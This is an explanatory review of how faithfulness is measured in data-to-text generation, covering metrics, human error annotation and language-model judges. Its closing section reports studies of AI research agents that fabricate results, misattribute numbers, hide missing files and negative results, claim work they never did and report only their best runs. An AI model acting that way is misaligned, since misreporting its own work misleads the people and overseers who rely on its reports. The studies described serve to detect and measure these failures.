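On E2E, a set of restaurant descriptions, the metric agreed with a handwritten checking program on 93.3 percent of texts when it only had to classify them as faulty or not, and on 91.1 percent when it also had to identify the kind of fault. On WebNLG, which covers many subjects, it agreed with crowdworkers' ratings on 77.5 percent. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 disagreements on WebNLG and judged the metric right in 42. If that share holds for all disagreements, and the metric and the crowdworkers were both right whenever they agreed,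 the metric's accuracy on WebNLG was about 87 percent.

The metric was less accurate on human-written texts, whose wording varied more. Its accuracy against expert annotations of restaurant descriptions was 70 percent for these texts and 97.8 percent for the output of one neural system. Current language models also vary their wording, so the figures above 90 percent may not apply to their output. The metric also handled simple inferences poorly, such as describing a price below £20 as "cheap".

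Entailment and BLEU scores can move in opposite directions. In the study by Merimi and colleagues, adding five examples to the prompt raised LLaDA's BLEU score from 11.3 to 22.0 out of 100 but lowered its entailment score from 0.78 to 0.52. The model probably learned from the examples to add details, as the reference texts do. The entailment scores aren't fully reliable either. GPT-Neo's was 0.32 with one example in the prompt, but annotators found none of its 30 descriptions faithful when the prompt had three examples.

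### Agreement with people

Researchers usually test a metric by calculating its correlation with human judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means no linear relationship. Dhingra and colleagues compared average scores for whole systems, while Rebuffel and colleagues appear to have compared scores for individual texts.

| Metric | WikiBio systems (Dhingra and colleagues) | WebNLG texts (Rebuffel and colleagues) | WikiBio texts (Rebuffel and colleagues) |
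|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.478 | 0.514 | 0.081 |
| PARENT | 0.838 | 0.640 | 0.095 |
| Fact extraction | 0.758 | – | – |
| Data-QuestEval | – | 0.735 | 0.182 |

PARENT's 0.838 is an average over two comparisons, one of which included only four systems. It is also a poor guide to how well PARENT judges single texts. When Dhingra and colleagues used PARENT to choose the better of two texts, its choice matched people's about 60 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for BLEU and 50 percent for guessing. Averaging over a thousand texts removes much of the noise in a metric, so a metric can rank systems well and still be nearly useless for deciding whether to publish a particular report.

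The WikiBio column suggests that results from short inputs may not hold for larger ones. WikiBio's tables are about ten times larger than WebNLG's sets of facts, and only Data-QuestEval had a correlation on WikiBio that was distinguishable from chance.

Agreement with people is also poor for statements that require an inference. In FreshTab, Onderková and colleagues found that the scores of TAPEX and a similar network, TAPAS, had correlations of only 0.11 and 0.12 with human annotations, compared with 0.53 for an LLM judge. TAPEX did better on simple statements than on those with more complex logic. Its scores also fell on new tables, even though annotators found fewer errors there.

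Alternatively, Onderková and Dušek had a language model translate statements into formal queries. Matching different names for the same thing, such as "mon" and "Monday", raised the share of human-written statements that the method confirmed from about 65 percent to 80 percent.

A failed query can reveal an ambiguity. According to one statement, the racing driver Felice Bonetto drove two different cars, but the table lists a Maserati, an Alfa Romeo 159A and an Alfa Romeo 159M. The statement is true only if the two Alfa Romeos count as one car. Onderková and Dušek plan to turn the method into a metric that counts such missing assumptions, but they haven't yet compared its results with human judgements of faithfulness.

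Simple word overlap can still be useful for other kinds of input. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which covers short highlights from hotel descriptions and reviews, it outperformed most trained metrics on unfamiliar data. Overlap can detect an invented swimming pool because the source doesn't contain those words, but it misses a number taken from the wrong row of a table because that number is already in the source.

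### Are larger models less faithful?

The choice of metric can reverse a study's conclusion. *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (Mahapatra and Garain, July 2024) reported that larger models tend to be less faithful. *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (Mahapatra and Garain, November 2024) reported that larger models are generally more consistent with the facts. Both studies trained the same 12 models, from five families, on the same five datasets.

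The July study measured faithfulness with BARTScore alone. This metric uses a language model called BART to calculate how probable each token of a text is, given the data and the preceding tokens. If the text has n tokens with probabilities P₁ to Pₙ,

BARTScore = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)^(1/n)

The score therefore measures how predictable the text is, which is related to faithfulness but not the same. A true statement in unusual words can score lower than a false one in common words. A single wrong number that is ten times less probable than the right one lowers the score of a 20-token text by only 11 percent.

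The November study used four other metrics, based on entailment, shared names, general agreement in content, and questions. These metrics mainly compared the generated text with the reference rather than the data. NEOverlap checks only the names of people, places and organisations, so it can't detect a wrong number. Three annotators also checked samples from six models against the data. The table compares the annotators' results with BARTScore from the July study. A higher BARTScore is supposed to mean a more faithful text.

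| Smaller and larger model | Dataset | Texts with factual errors, by annotators | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 0.2B and 0.7B | E2E | 23% → 15% | 0.091 → 0.093 |
| | DART | 32% → 22% | 0.067 → 0.068 |
| | WikiTableText | 37% → 32% | 0.072 → 0.072 |
| OPT, 2.7B and 13B | E2E | 19% → 16% | 0.057 → 0.050 |
| | DART | 25% → 22% | 0.063 → 0.063 |
| | WikiTableText | 18% → 14% | 0.068 → 0.065 |
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | E2E | 12% → 12% | 0.094 → 0.089 |
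| | DART | 15% → 17% | 0.073 → 0.074 |
| | WikiTableText | 21% → 17% | 0.062 → 0.061 |

The annotators found fewer errors in the larger model's texts in seven of the nine comparisons, while BARTScore was higher for the larger model in only three. But the results in the two columns come from different texts. The July study used beam search, which looks for a highly probable text, and the November study sampled words at random from the more probable ones. The studies also trained the T5 and BART models differently.

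The July results allow a cleaner test, because Mahapatra and Garain also calculated PARENT for the same texts, as a measure of informativeness. I compared the smallest and largest model of each family on each dataset, which gave 25 comparisons. From the smallest model to the largest, BARTScore fell in 16 comparisons and rose in six, while PARENT rose in 16 and fell in seven. The texts were identical, so the metric alone caused this reversal. PARENT also rewards similarity to the reference, so its rise doesn't prove that the larger models were more faithful.

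The human check only weakly supports the November conclusion. Mahapatra and Garain say they took majority votes on 20 texts for each model and dataset, which could produce only multiples of 5 percent. Fifteen of the 18 published percentages are not multiples of 5, so the sample size is unclear. The models are also old, and neither study can settle how model size affects faithfulness in current ones.

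### Metrics in current use

Researchers still report BLEU and PARENT, mostly to allow comparison with earlier work. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) calculated eight reference-based metrics and also had LLM judges answer yes-or-no questions about each text and its data. The reference-based metrics agreed with one another but only weakly with the judges.

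On one test set, T5-large, an older model trained on the task, scored 58.6 out of 100 on BLEU, while GPT-5 mini, which received only instructions and examples, scored 51.9. T5-large also scored higher on PARENT. Yet the judges found fewer contradictions and omissions in the texts of prompted models than in those of trained ones. When people labelled 220 texts, half from a trained model and half from a prompted one, they found problems in similar shares of the two models' texts. The trained model more often garbled or omitted facts, and the prompted one more often added unsupported details.

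Many newer datasets have no reference texts, so BLEU and PARENT can't be used. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* instead uses LLM judges to compare each text with its data, marking errors and checking how much of the data the text covers.

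## Human annotators and language models as judges

Researchers validate automatic metrics against human judgements, so they need a reliable way to collect them. *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) describes a procedure for basketball summaries of about 300 words, which systems write from tables of statistics. Three people read each summary and mark every error.

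### Marking every error

Annotators put each error into one of six categories. These examples use the sales table.

| Category | Sentence | Words to mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | The North had the highest revenue in 2025. | North | It was the East |
| Number | The four regions brought in €5,232,000 in 2025. | €5,232,000 | The total was €5,332,000 |
| Word | Revenue in the South rose. | rose | It fell |
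| Context | The North stood out with growth of 10 percent. | stood out | The West grew just as fast |
| Not checkable | The company hopes to expand in the South. | hopes to expand | The data contain no plans |
| Other | Revenue in the West won by the East. | won by the East | The phrase makes no sense |

Thomson and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. The workers had American degrees, passed a test on a text that the researchers had already annotated, and received about four pages of instructions. A curator then compared the three annotated versions of each text and kept the errors that at least two people had found. Annotating one text cost $30. At that price, checking ten systems on a thousand tables would cost $300,000.

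The annotators judged whether a statement was true of the real game, even if the system had no data to support it. If the data show only that the Memphis Grizzlies played at home, "in Memphis" is a guess, but it counts as correct if the game took place there. Thomson and colleagues chose this standard because they want systems to make such likely inferences, and because they found it more practical to have people who know the sport check facts than to work out what data a system had received. Their error counts therefore measure truth rather than faithfulness to the data.

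Some sentences can be corrected in more than one way. Suppose a summary says "Revenue in the South rose from €610,000 to €671,000", but this is true of the West instead. An annotator can mark "South" as the only error, or keep "South" and mark "rose" and both figures. Annotators are told to choose the correction with the fewest errors, but they don't always find it. One summary mentioned a player called "Dwyane Dragic", who doesn't exist. One annotator took this to mean Goran Dragić and marked seven errors in the sentence, while another assumed it meant Lou Williams and marked nine.

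### How many errors people find

The curated list contained 1,836 errors in 90 texts from three neural systems. All three annotators had marked exactly the same words and chosen the same category for 1,040 of these errors. Four people, including the original three, rechecked the other 796, and for 95 percent of those, at least three of the four confirmed the error. If the 1,040 unchecked errors were all valid, then 98 percent of the list was valid.

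Individual annotators found 82 to 87 percent of the confirmed errors, and any two together found at least about 96 percent. These figures somewhat overstate how many errors annotators catch, because an error that only one person noticed usually wasn't counted as confirmed. In a fairer test, Thomson and colleagues planted 355 errors in 40 human-written summaries by changing names, numbers and words. At least two of the three annotators found 94 percent of these errors, though the errors were simple.

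The annotators also found errors that the human writers had made themselves. The table gives the average number of errors per text, excluding the planted ones. The totals include the rare errors in the "other" category.

| Source of the text | Name | Number | Word | Context | Not checkable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural system, 2017 | 6.50 | 10.33 | 6.30 | 0.17 | 1.03 | 24.33 |
| Neural system, 2019 | 5.67 | 7.50 | 4.37 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 18.80 |
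| Neural system, 2020 | 5.53 | 4.67 | 4.63 | 1.13 | 0.83 | 16.83 |
| Human writers | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 3.25 | 4.83 |

Two thirds of the marks on the human texts were for statements that annotators couldn't check, probably because the writers drew on first-hand information and knowledge of earlier games. The remaining marks came to 1.6 errors per text, more than Thomson and colleagues had expected. One writer wrote that a player was on court for 43 minutes instead of 34, and others seem to have copied a figure from the next row or column.

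Results from neural systems that are now obsolete still show a weakness in fact extraction as a metric. It gave the 2019 and 2020 systems a precision of more than 87 percent, although their texts averaged 17 to 19 errors. The extractor learned only from facts that were in the data, so it often fails to recognise invented ones.

In 2021, Thomson and Reiter held a competition to find cheaper methods. The entries had to find 622 errors in 30 of the texts.

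| Method | Errors found | Correct share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| A program marks suspicious words and a person decides | 84% | 88% |
| The same program without the person | 50% | 33% |
| Best fully automatic entry | 69% | 76% |

The best automatic entry found about three quarters of the wrong names and numbers, half of the wrong words, and none of the errors in the other three categories. All three fully automatic entries missed the same 84 errors. Most of these were in complex statements, such as comparisons of two teams or claims that someone was "the only other" player to reach ten points. To check an "only other" claim, a program has to look at the whole team and at which players the text has already mentioned.

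### Different definitions of the same error

Most human evaluations are documented less thoroughly. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024, nine of them on data-to-text generation. Most compared the text with its input, but seven used outside knowledge, and in 11 it was unclear what the annotators checked the text against. Some papers treated hallucination as a single phenomenon, while others divided it into several types.

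How annotators define a hallucination can change the results. If a model adds a true cause that isn't in the table, an annotator who compares the text with the table will mark it as a hallucination. An annotator who checks the text against real-world facts, or who marks only contradictions, won't mark it.

Only eight of the 64 evaluations reported all ten details the survey looked for. About two thirds described no quality control, and 27 gave no figure for agreement between annotators. Of the 37 that reported agreement, 20 described it as high, 15 as medium and two as low. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that some researchers with poor agreement chose not to report it, so the published figures probably make the task look easier than it is.

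### Marking words instead of giving a score

Thomson and colleagues' procedure is a form of span annotation, in which a judge marks each stretch of faulty words and labels it. Twelve of the surveyed evaluations used span annotation, 28 used categories such as "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated", and 14 used a rating scale.

A judge might give the sentence "Revenue in the South was €671,000 in 2025, and all four regions grew" 2 out of 5 for accuracy, which doesn't tell the developer what to fix. A span annotator would mark "€671,000" as a wrong number and "all four" as a false claim. Someone else can check both marks against the table, and a developer can count how often a system makes each kind of error. Researchers can also label each error's severity. In a basketball summary, reporting 10 rebounds instead of 9 may matter more than reporting 8, because 10 rebounds count toward a "double-double",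 which summaries often mention.

Annotators agree less often on which words in a text are wrong than on whether the text contains an error. Two people independently marked each response in *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of annotated model output that includes data-to-text generation. They agreed on 91.8 percent of responses but only 78.8 percent of spans.

Part of the difference comes from where people start and end a mark. A common measure of agreement divides the number of characters that both judges marked by the number that at least one of them marked. If one marks "€671,000" and the other "South was €671,000", the result is 8/18, or 0.44, even though both found the same error. This makes low scores hard to interpret. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to find hallucinated spans in texts about images. The best systems scored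 0.51, which could mean that they missed many errors or that they found most of them but marked slightly different words.

### Applying van Deemter's categories

Annotators using Van Deemter's scheme don't have to decide which words to mark, because they classify a text by whether it follows from the data and whether the data follow from it. The scheme has seven categories of hallucination. In *A Logic-Based Approach to Hallucinations in Data-to-Text NLG*, Calò, Mahamood and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and language models can use it on texts from two domains, including descriptions of logical formulae.

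People's accuracy in choosing the right category was low to modest, depending on the domain, and their judgements differed from the models'. Calò concludes in the thesis that the scheme is usable but not straightforward. Calò also concludes that models show potential as annotators, which would make it practical to classify many more texts.

People can score low on this task without overlooking wrong facts, because strict logic requires them to ignore inferences that they would normally make. Suppose the data record that revenue grew in the North, East and West and shrank in the South, and the text reads "Revenue grew in the North, the East and the West." Most readers would infer that revenue did not grow in the South and might call the text complete. By strict logic, it could have grown there too, so the text is too weak to convey all the data. A model that applies the definitions more literally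 would score higher, but it might be worse at predicting what readers will believe.

### Model judges in late 2026

An LLM judge costs far less than three trained annotators, and in FreshTab its scores agreed with human scores much better than the trained networks' scores did. Two studies from October 2026 checked newer judges on structured data. Their findings agree on contradictions but differ on added details.

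Priyanka and colleagues compared the labels from two of their judges, a DeepSeek model and a GLM model, with a researcher's hand labels for 220 texts. Ten texts, all by T5-large, contradicted the data or garbled a name. DeepSeek detected all ten and GLM detected eight. The judges flagged only one of the twelve texts that contained an unsupported elaboration.

The judges tend to miss elaborations, which distorts comparisons between systems. All nine problems in the texts of the prompted model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, were elaborations, so the judges detected hardly any of them and made Nemotron look far better than T5-large. Priyanka and colleagues therefore recommend treating the judges' scores only as rates of contradictions and garbled names.

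The judge in *LEMON* (2026), which listed the hallucinated passages in each text, had the opposite weakness. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, its mistakes were mainly false alarms, particularly in data-to-text generation and question answering, and it rarely missed a clear hallucination. Most of its flags were correct, and it was especially reliable on invented facts and contradictions of the record.

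The instructions may explain part of the difference, since a judge that has to list faulty stretches of text may be more inclined to find some than one that answers yes or no. In *Justify Your Prompts!*, Calò, Howcroft and colleagues (2026) warn that a model's results can vary drastically with the prompt. The samples are also small. A judge that misses one error in five would still catch all ten errors in a set of ten about 11 percent of the time. Priyanka and colleagues' inputs had at most seven facts, so their results are weak evidence of how well a judge would assess a description of a large table.

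### When the judge repeats the writer's mistake

To check a figure in a description, a judge has to find the right cell, just as the writer did. If the table is wide and written row by row, both have to match values to headings that are far away in the text. The judge also reads a sentence that already proposes an answer. For example, the judge that Yang, Zhu and colleagues used to count data referencing errors accepted a gold-medal count reported as silver unless the judge was given the correct answer.

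A language model used as a judge can miss errors if it misreads the table in the same way as the model that wrote the text. Suppose the writer makes 1,000 claims and gets 20 wrong, and the judge also misreads the table for 20 of the 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, they will overlap on fewer than one claim on average. But some cells may be hard for any model to find, and if the judge repeats half of the writer's mistakes, it will miss 10 of the 20 errors.

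| | Independent mistakes | Half of the writer's mistakes repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | About 20 | 10 |
| Wrong claims accepted | Almost none | 10 |
| Correct claims flagged | About 20 | 10 |
| Total flags | About 40 | 20 |

The judge misreads the table equally often in both cases, but in the second case it raises half as many flags and misses half of the errors. A developer who saw only the flags would think the writer had done better. Half of the flags are false alarms in both cases. When errors are rare, even an accurate judge will raise many false alarms, because it has so many correct claims to misread.

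A judge and a writer can also share memorized facts. If the writer replaces a value in the data with one from memory, a judge with the same memory may approve it. The judge may also reject a text that faithfully repeats data contradicting its memory. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tries to prevent this by telling the judge to treat every fact in the data as true and never to penalise implausibility. Even a period "from 2000 to 1900" counts as faithful if it matches the data. The instruction should help, but the judge may not always follow it.

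### Ways to make a judge more reliable

Giving the judge the correct answer keeps it from repeating the writer's misreading of the data. This works for test questions with known answers, but a company checking a new report has no such answer to supply. Even when a reference text exists, it may cover only some of the many claims in a description.

A judge from a different model family should help with mistakes specific to one model, but it helps less with mistakes caused by the table or the task. DeepSeek and GLM come from different developers, yet together they flagged only one of the 12 elaborations. Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence that a text is faithful.

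Shorter segments leave fewer values for the judge to check at once, but the table stays the same size, and some errors can't be detected from a single sentence. For example, "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" is misleading only because the sentence before it is about the other team. The judge should therefore see the preceding text with each segment and be instructed to judge only the new part.

The judge could also read the table in a different format from the writer. If the writer had the sales table row by row, the judge could have it as a list of entries such as "South, 2025: 893", where each figure is next to both of its labels. The experiments on serialization suggest this would make the two less likely to choose the same wrong cell, though it wouldn't help with headings that are ambiguous in any format.

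Code remains the best way to check counts, totals and words such as "all", but a model has to translate each sentence into a test first. In the experiment by Eida and colleagues, some of these tests accepted false statements. Code is also little help with misleading wording, which a person or an LLM judge still has to assess.

Developers can easily test any judge, human or model, by planting errors in descriptions that people have verified. They can swap a figure with its neighbour in the table, delete a region or change "rose" to "fell", then count how many of the changes the judge finds. The unchanged descriptions show how often the judge raises false alarms. A judge that fails this test is not ready to check reports, and even one that passes may miss some real errors, which are more varied than planted ones.

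## Wrong numbers in reports written by AI agents

Metrics and judges check a description by comparing it with a table. When an AI agent collects the data, runs the analysis and writes the report, the numbers are spread across a folder of files it produced along the way instead of collected in a single table. Suppose an agent compares three methods of forecasting revenue in four regions, repeats each run ten times and records five measures per run. It has 3 × 4 × 10 × 5 = 600 results before it calculates any averages. Logs, settings and abandoned attempts can add thousands more numbers, many with cryptic labels such as `rel_l2_std`. The agent has to pick the right entry from these files for every number in the report.

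Readers can rarely check that choice. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication* that people often read an agent's report without seeing its code, logs or intermediate files. An agent can also report an experiment that it never ran, an error that a model describing a finished table cannot make.

### Nine agents and 135 papers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested agents on unsolved research problems. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine agents each received the original paper with its code and data, suitable computing power and no time limit. They had to submit a new paper with their code and logs, and the instructions required every number in the paper to be traceable to a log entry.

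OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then judged every paper four times. Its integrity check had about 18 criteria per paper, such as whether the reported values match the logs and whether the code implements the method described. A paper passed only if it met all of them. Of the 135 papers, 21 passed, and none of those met the scientists' requirements for completeness and scientific success.

| Agent's model | Papers that passed, of 15 | Papers with numbers that contradict the evidence | Integrity criteria met, average |
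|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 3 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 13 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 12 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 13 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 14 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 57.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 11 | 54.4% |

The all-or-nothing rule exaggerates some of the differences between agents. If failures were independent, an agent that met each of 18 criteria 98 percent of the time would meet them all on about ten of 15 papers. At 90 percent it would do so on two, and at 66 percent on none. But a large gap remained when Lee and colleagues required only 90 percent of the criteria. The top three agents then succeeded on 13, nine and nine papers, and the other six still succeeded on none.

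GPT-6 Astra's ratings call for caution because it also wrote the papers it rated highest, although a second judge from another company also rated OpenAI's agents best. Lee and colleagues found that the automatic grading agreed with all 41 of the scientists' comments about whether a paper had reached its research goal, but that comparison did not test whether the judge was right about integrity.

The most common problem, found in 90 papers, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. In 85 papers, numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 papers reported work that the agent had not done. Only two presented values typed into the program as if the program had calculated them.

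### Real numbers from the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues broke these verdicts down by criterion to find out how wrong numbers got into the papers. The code and paper did not match in 52 percent of the cases where that criterion applied, numbers were not traceable in 38 percent, and values were hard-coded in 1 percent. In typical failures, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

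They then examined 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. For each number, an annotator saw the surrounding passage and the three entries in the agent's files that matched it best. The annotator could also open other files before choosing a label.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | An entry gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for another experiment, measure, run, dataset or statistic | 47 |
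| Not found | No entry supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the program extracted it by mistake | 45 |

Of the 53 results without proper support, 47 (89 percent) had the label "wrong source". The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had traced. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate the share at 81 percent. Their figures also imply that roughly a quarter to a third of all results in such papers lack proper support.

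Here are some of the misattributed values:

| What the paper reported | Where the value occurred |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation from a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The result of the baseline it was supposed to improve on |
| An average over three runs | The result of a single run |
| An error of 0.144 for the control | The result of a different arm of the experiment |
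| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A log line recording that one step took 1.57 seconds |

The first four resemble the wrong-row and wrong-column errors in the sales table. The fifth looks more like a coincidence, and coincidences are a serious problem for this method. Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 1,351 reported values and added 7 to the last digit of each, turning 0.4583 into 0.4590, for example. Of these altered values, 88 percent still matched some number in the agent's files. An invented number would usually have a match too, and an annotator would probably label it "wrong source". If all 53 unsupported numbers were inventions and matched at the same rate, about 47 would have a match by chance, which is the number the annotators found.

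The count alone therefore doesn't show whether the numbers were misattributed or invented. The sources of the matches are better evidence. Only a few matches came from unrelated lines such as timers, and the rest came from related quantities, such as the same measure for the baseline. Chance alone should produce more unrelated matches than that. But files full of similar results can also produce related matches by chance, so "four in five" is the share of unsupported numbers that have a match elsewhere in the files, and the share that were truly misattributed is probably lower.

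The sample has other limits. It covers 18 papers from one benchmark, and with only six numbers in the "not found" group, the estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points. It leaves out whole numbers, so it doesn't cover miscounted runs or participants. Both annotators were also authors of the study. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both checked, but when the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers, five labels changed, all to "wrong source". The "not found" numbers were not necessarily invented, since an agent may have calculated a value without saving it or taken it from an earlier publication.

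### Invented results

Agents have also invented results. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave ten machine-learning research tasks to Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of a real experiment. According to the logs, the agent generated plausible results after a program crashed or when required software was missing. It sometimes did so even when the instructions told it not to fabricate anything.

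Human reviewers, who mainly read the papers, noticed results that made no sense. In one paper, random sampling scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. The LLM judge, which could also inspect the code and logs, found more cases. Agents can also invent plausible numbers, which are harder to catch from the paper alone.

Eight out of ten is a small sample, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 45 to 97 percent. The model is also from early 2025. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer systems on 100 tasks based on published research. A judge with access to all the files from the 800 runs sorted the failures into 45 patterns.

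About 31 percent of the failures were claims or plans that were not grounded in the code, data, logs or literature. Invented evidence, including fake sources and citations and numbers for runs that never took place, accounted for a sixth of this group, or about 5 percent of all failures. Two thirds of the group were other unsupported claims, such as conclusions that the method could not justify or descriptions of a procedure that the code did not implement.

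The judge flagged invented results in 3 of 100 runs for both Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7 Max. Other unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight systems. On 50 runs that experts had also annotated, the judge found 81 percent of the failures, and 85 percent of its flags were correct. These two percentages cover all 45 patterns together, so a count as low as 3 is uncertain, but the difference between 3 and 36 is too large to be noise.

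In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) catalogued 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group had built for climate and other Earth-science data. When downloads failed, agents filled variables with random numbers and gave them names that suggested climate-model output. Some early versions published synthetic climate averages and cited real but unrelated datasets. In a smaller case, an agent put an inland city "approximately 392 kilometres" from the nearest coast, although it had no data on distances. The figure was roughly right, which made the fabrication harder to notice.

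Kuznetsov and colleagues selected the incidents in the catalogue to illustrate kinds of failure, so they warn against using it to calculate rates. The catalogue does show that fabrication also happens in systems that scientists build for their own field.

### Why the proportions differ

Invented numbers seem to be the main error in MLR-Bench, and misattributed numbers in the papers examined in Into the Unknown. One reason is that MLR-Bench counted papers, while Into the Unknown counted numbers, so both findings could be true of the same reports. Suppose ten reports each contain four misattributed numbers, and eight of them also contain one invented number. Then 80 percent of the reports contain an invented number, but 83 percent of the wrong numbers (40 of 48) are misattributed.

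The agents also worked under different conditions. In MLR-Bench, many experiments failed to run, so the agents had no real results to report. The agents in Into the Unknown started with working code and data, had no deadline, and could resume unfinished work up to five times. They therefore produced many real results and had many chances to pick the wrong one. Their models were also more than a year newer, and Fei and colleagues found fewer fabrications in the strongest systems.

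The third reason is that a result can be traceable even if the data behind it are made up. If an agent fills a file with random numbers, calculates their average and reports it correctly, Alfaqeeh and colleagues' scheme would count the average as traceable, because the label depends on where a number came from and not on whether the experiment was real. Chen and colleagues would call the same result fabricated. The finding that only six of 211 results had no match in the files is therefore weak evidence that the data behind the other 205 were genuine. The low rate of hard-coded values is somewhat better evidence, though it covers results typed into a program and not random input data.

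The misattribution finding also covers only numbers. According to the judge, half of the papers in Into the Unknown claimed work the agent never did, and a paper can do that while quoting every number correctly.

### Obstacles and results left out

An agent that can't find the South's file for 2025 has the same options as a program that reads a blank cell. It could leave the region out of the total, or use the South's 2024 figure and report total revenue of €5,389,000. Either total misleads readers unless the agent also reports that the file is missing.

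When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

Two incidents in Kuznetsov and colleagues' catalogue show how much disclosure matters. In one, an agent lost access to a high-resolution climate model, replaced it with another version and recorded the change in its log, where a later audit found it. In the other, a study had selected ten models, three of them for their high resolution. A later session replaced those three with standard versions but still presented the result as coming from "the ten selected models". The agent mentioned smaller substitutions in footnotes but not this one. In a third and more extreme session, the data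 extraction failed completely, and the system still wrote a fluent answer that used no climate-model data.

Agents also leave out unwelcome results. Fei and colleagues' judge found overclaiming with concealed negative results in 78.1 percent of runs. In 82.5 percent, the agent identified a critical flaw while reviewing its own work but did not revise its conclusion. One agent reported that a simple model had predicted energy use 22.4 percent better than a neural network. The arithmetic was correct, but the neural network had hardly learned anything. It explained under 8 percent of the variation in the data, and the agent noted that more than 60 percent is typical. The agent called the finding "uninterpretable" in its review section but still opened the abstract with the 22.4 percent figure.

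By contrast, only 5 percent of the cases in *Into the Unknown* failed the criterion on selective reporting. The two rates are not comparable, because Fei and colleagues report the share of whole runs with at least one instance. Their category also includes exaggerated claims, which are much more common than hidden experiments.

### Slips, selective reporting and deception

A wrong or missing number can have different causes. The agent may make an honest mistake, such as picking the wrong entry or overlooking a gap. It may report selectively, choosing real numbers from a larger set without telling the reader. It is deception only if the agent had the correct information and wrote something else to mislead the reader.

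*Into the Unknown* describes a slip by Claude Fable 5. The agent planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but the program that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that everything had run, and based it on the first program's list instead of the original plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs were missing. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found that in 58 the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work.

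Selective reporting can mislead even when every number is correct. If an agent repeats an experiment ten times and the results vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best result will be about 1.5 points above the average, so reporting only that run makes the method look better than it is. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe such a case from *InnovationEval*, a 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI. Agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. When the researchers removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

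Agents can also reach opposite conclusions from the same data by choosing different analyses. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey. One had to show that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other that there is no link. Both had to make defensible choices about whom to include and what to adjust for, and both reached the conclusion they were assigned.

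| Agent's goal | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The second agent reported its result per 1 nmol/L, which made the two results harder to compare. On the same scale, the first agent's estimate lies within the second agent's interval, so the numbers are compatible and the agents disagree mainly in the conclusions they drew. The demonstration shows that this can happen but not how often it happens unprompted, because it was small, used one dataset, and Fa and Culjak told the agents what to find.

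To tell the three causes apart, an investigator needs more than the report:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Slip | The logs show a copying or planning mistake, and such mistakes help and hurt the agent's conclusion about equally often |
| Selective reporting | The reported numbers are real, but the files contain less favourable runs or analyses that the report leaves out |
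| Deception | Before writing the false statement, the agent noted the correct result or planned to hide it |

A useful first test for deception is whether the errors tend to favour the agent's own method. Suppose 20 misattributed numbers affect the comparison between that method and a rival, and 17 of them favour the agent's. If slips were equally likely to go either way, 17 or more would favour the agent's method only about once in 800 samples. Deception could explain this pattern, but an agent that rechecks disappointing results more carefully than pleasing ones would also produce it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues sort misattributed numbers by where they came from, not by which method they favour, so their results don't show whether the errors lean towards the agent's method.

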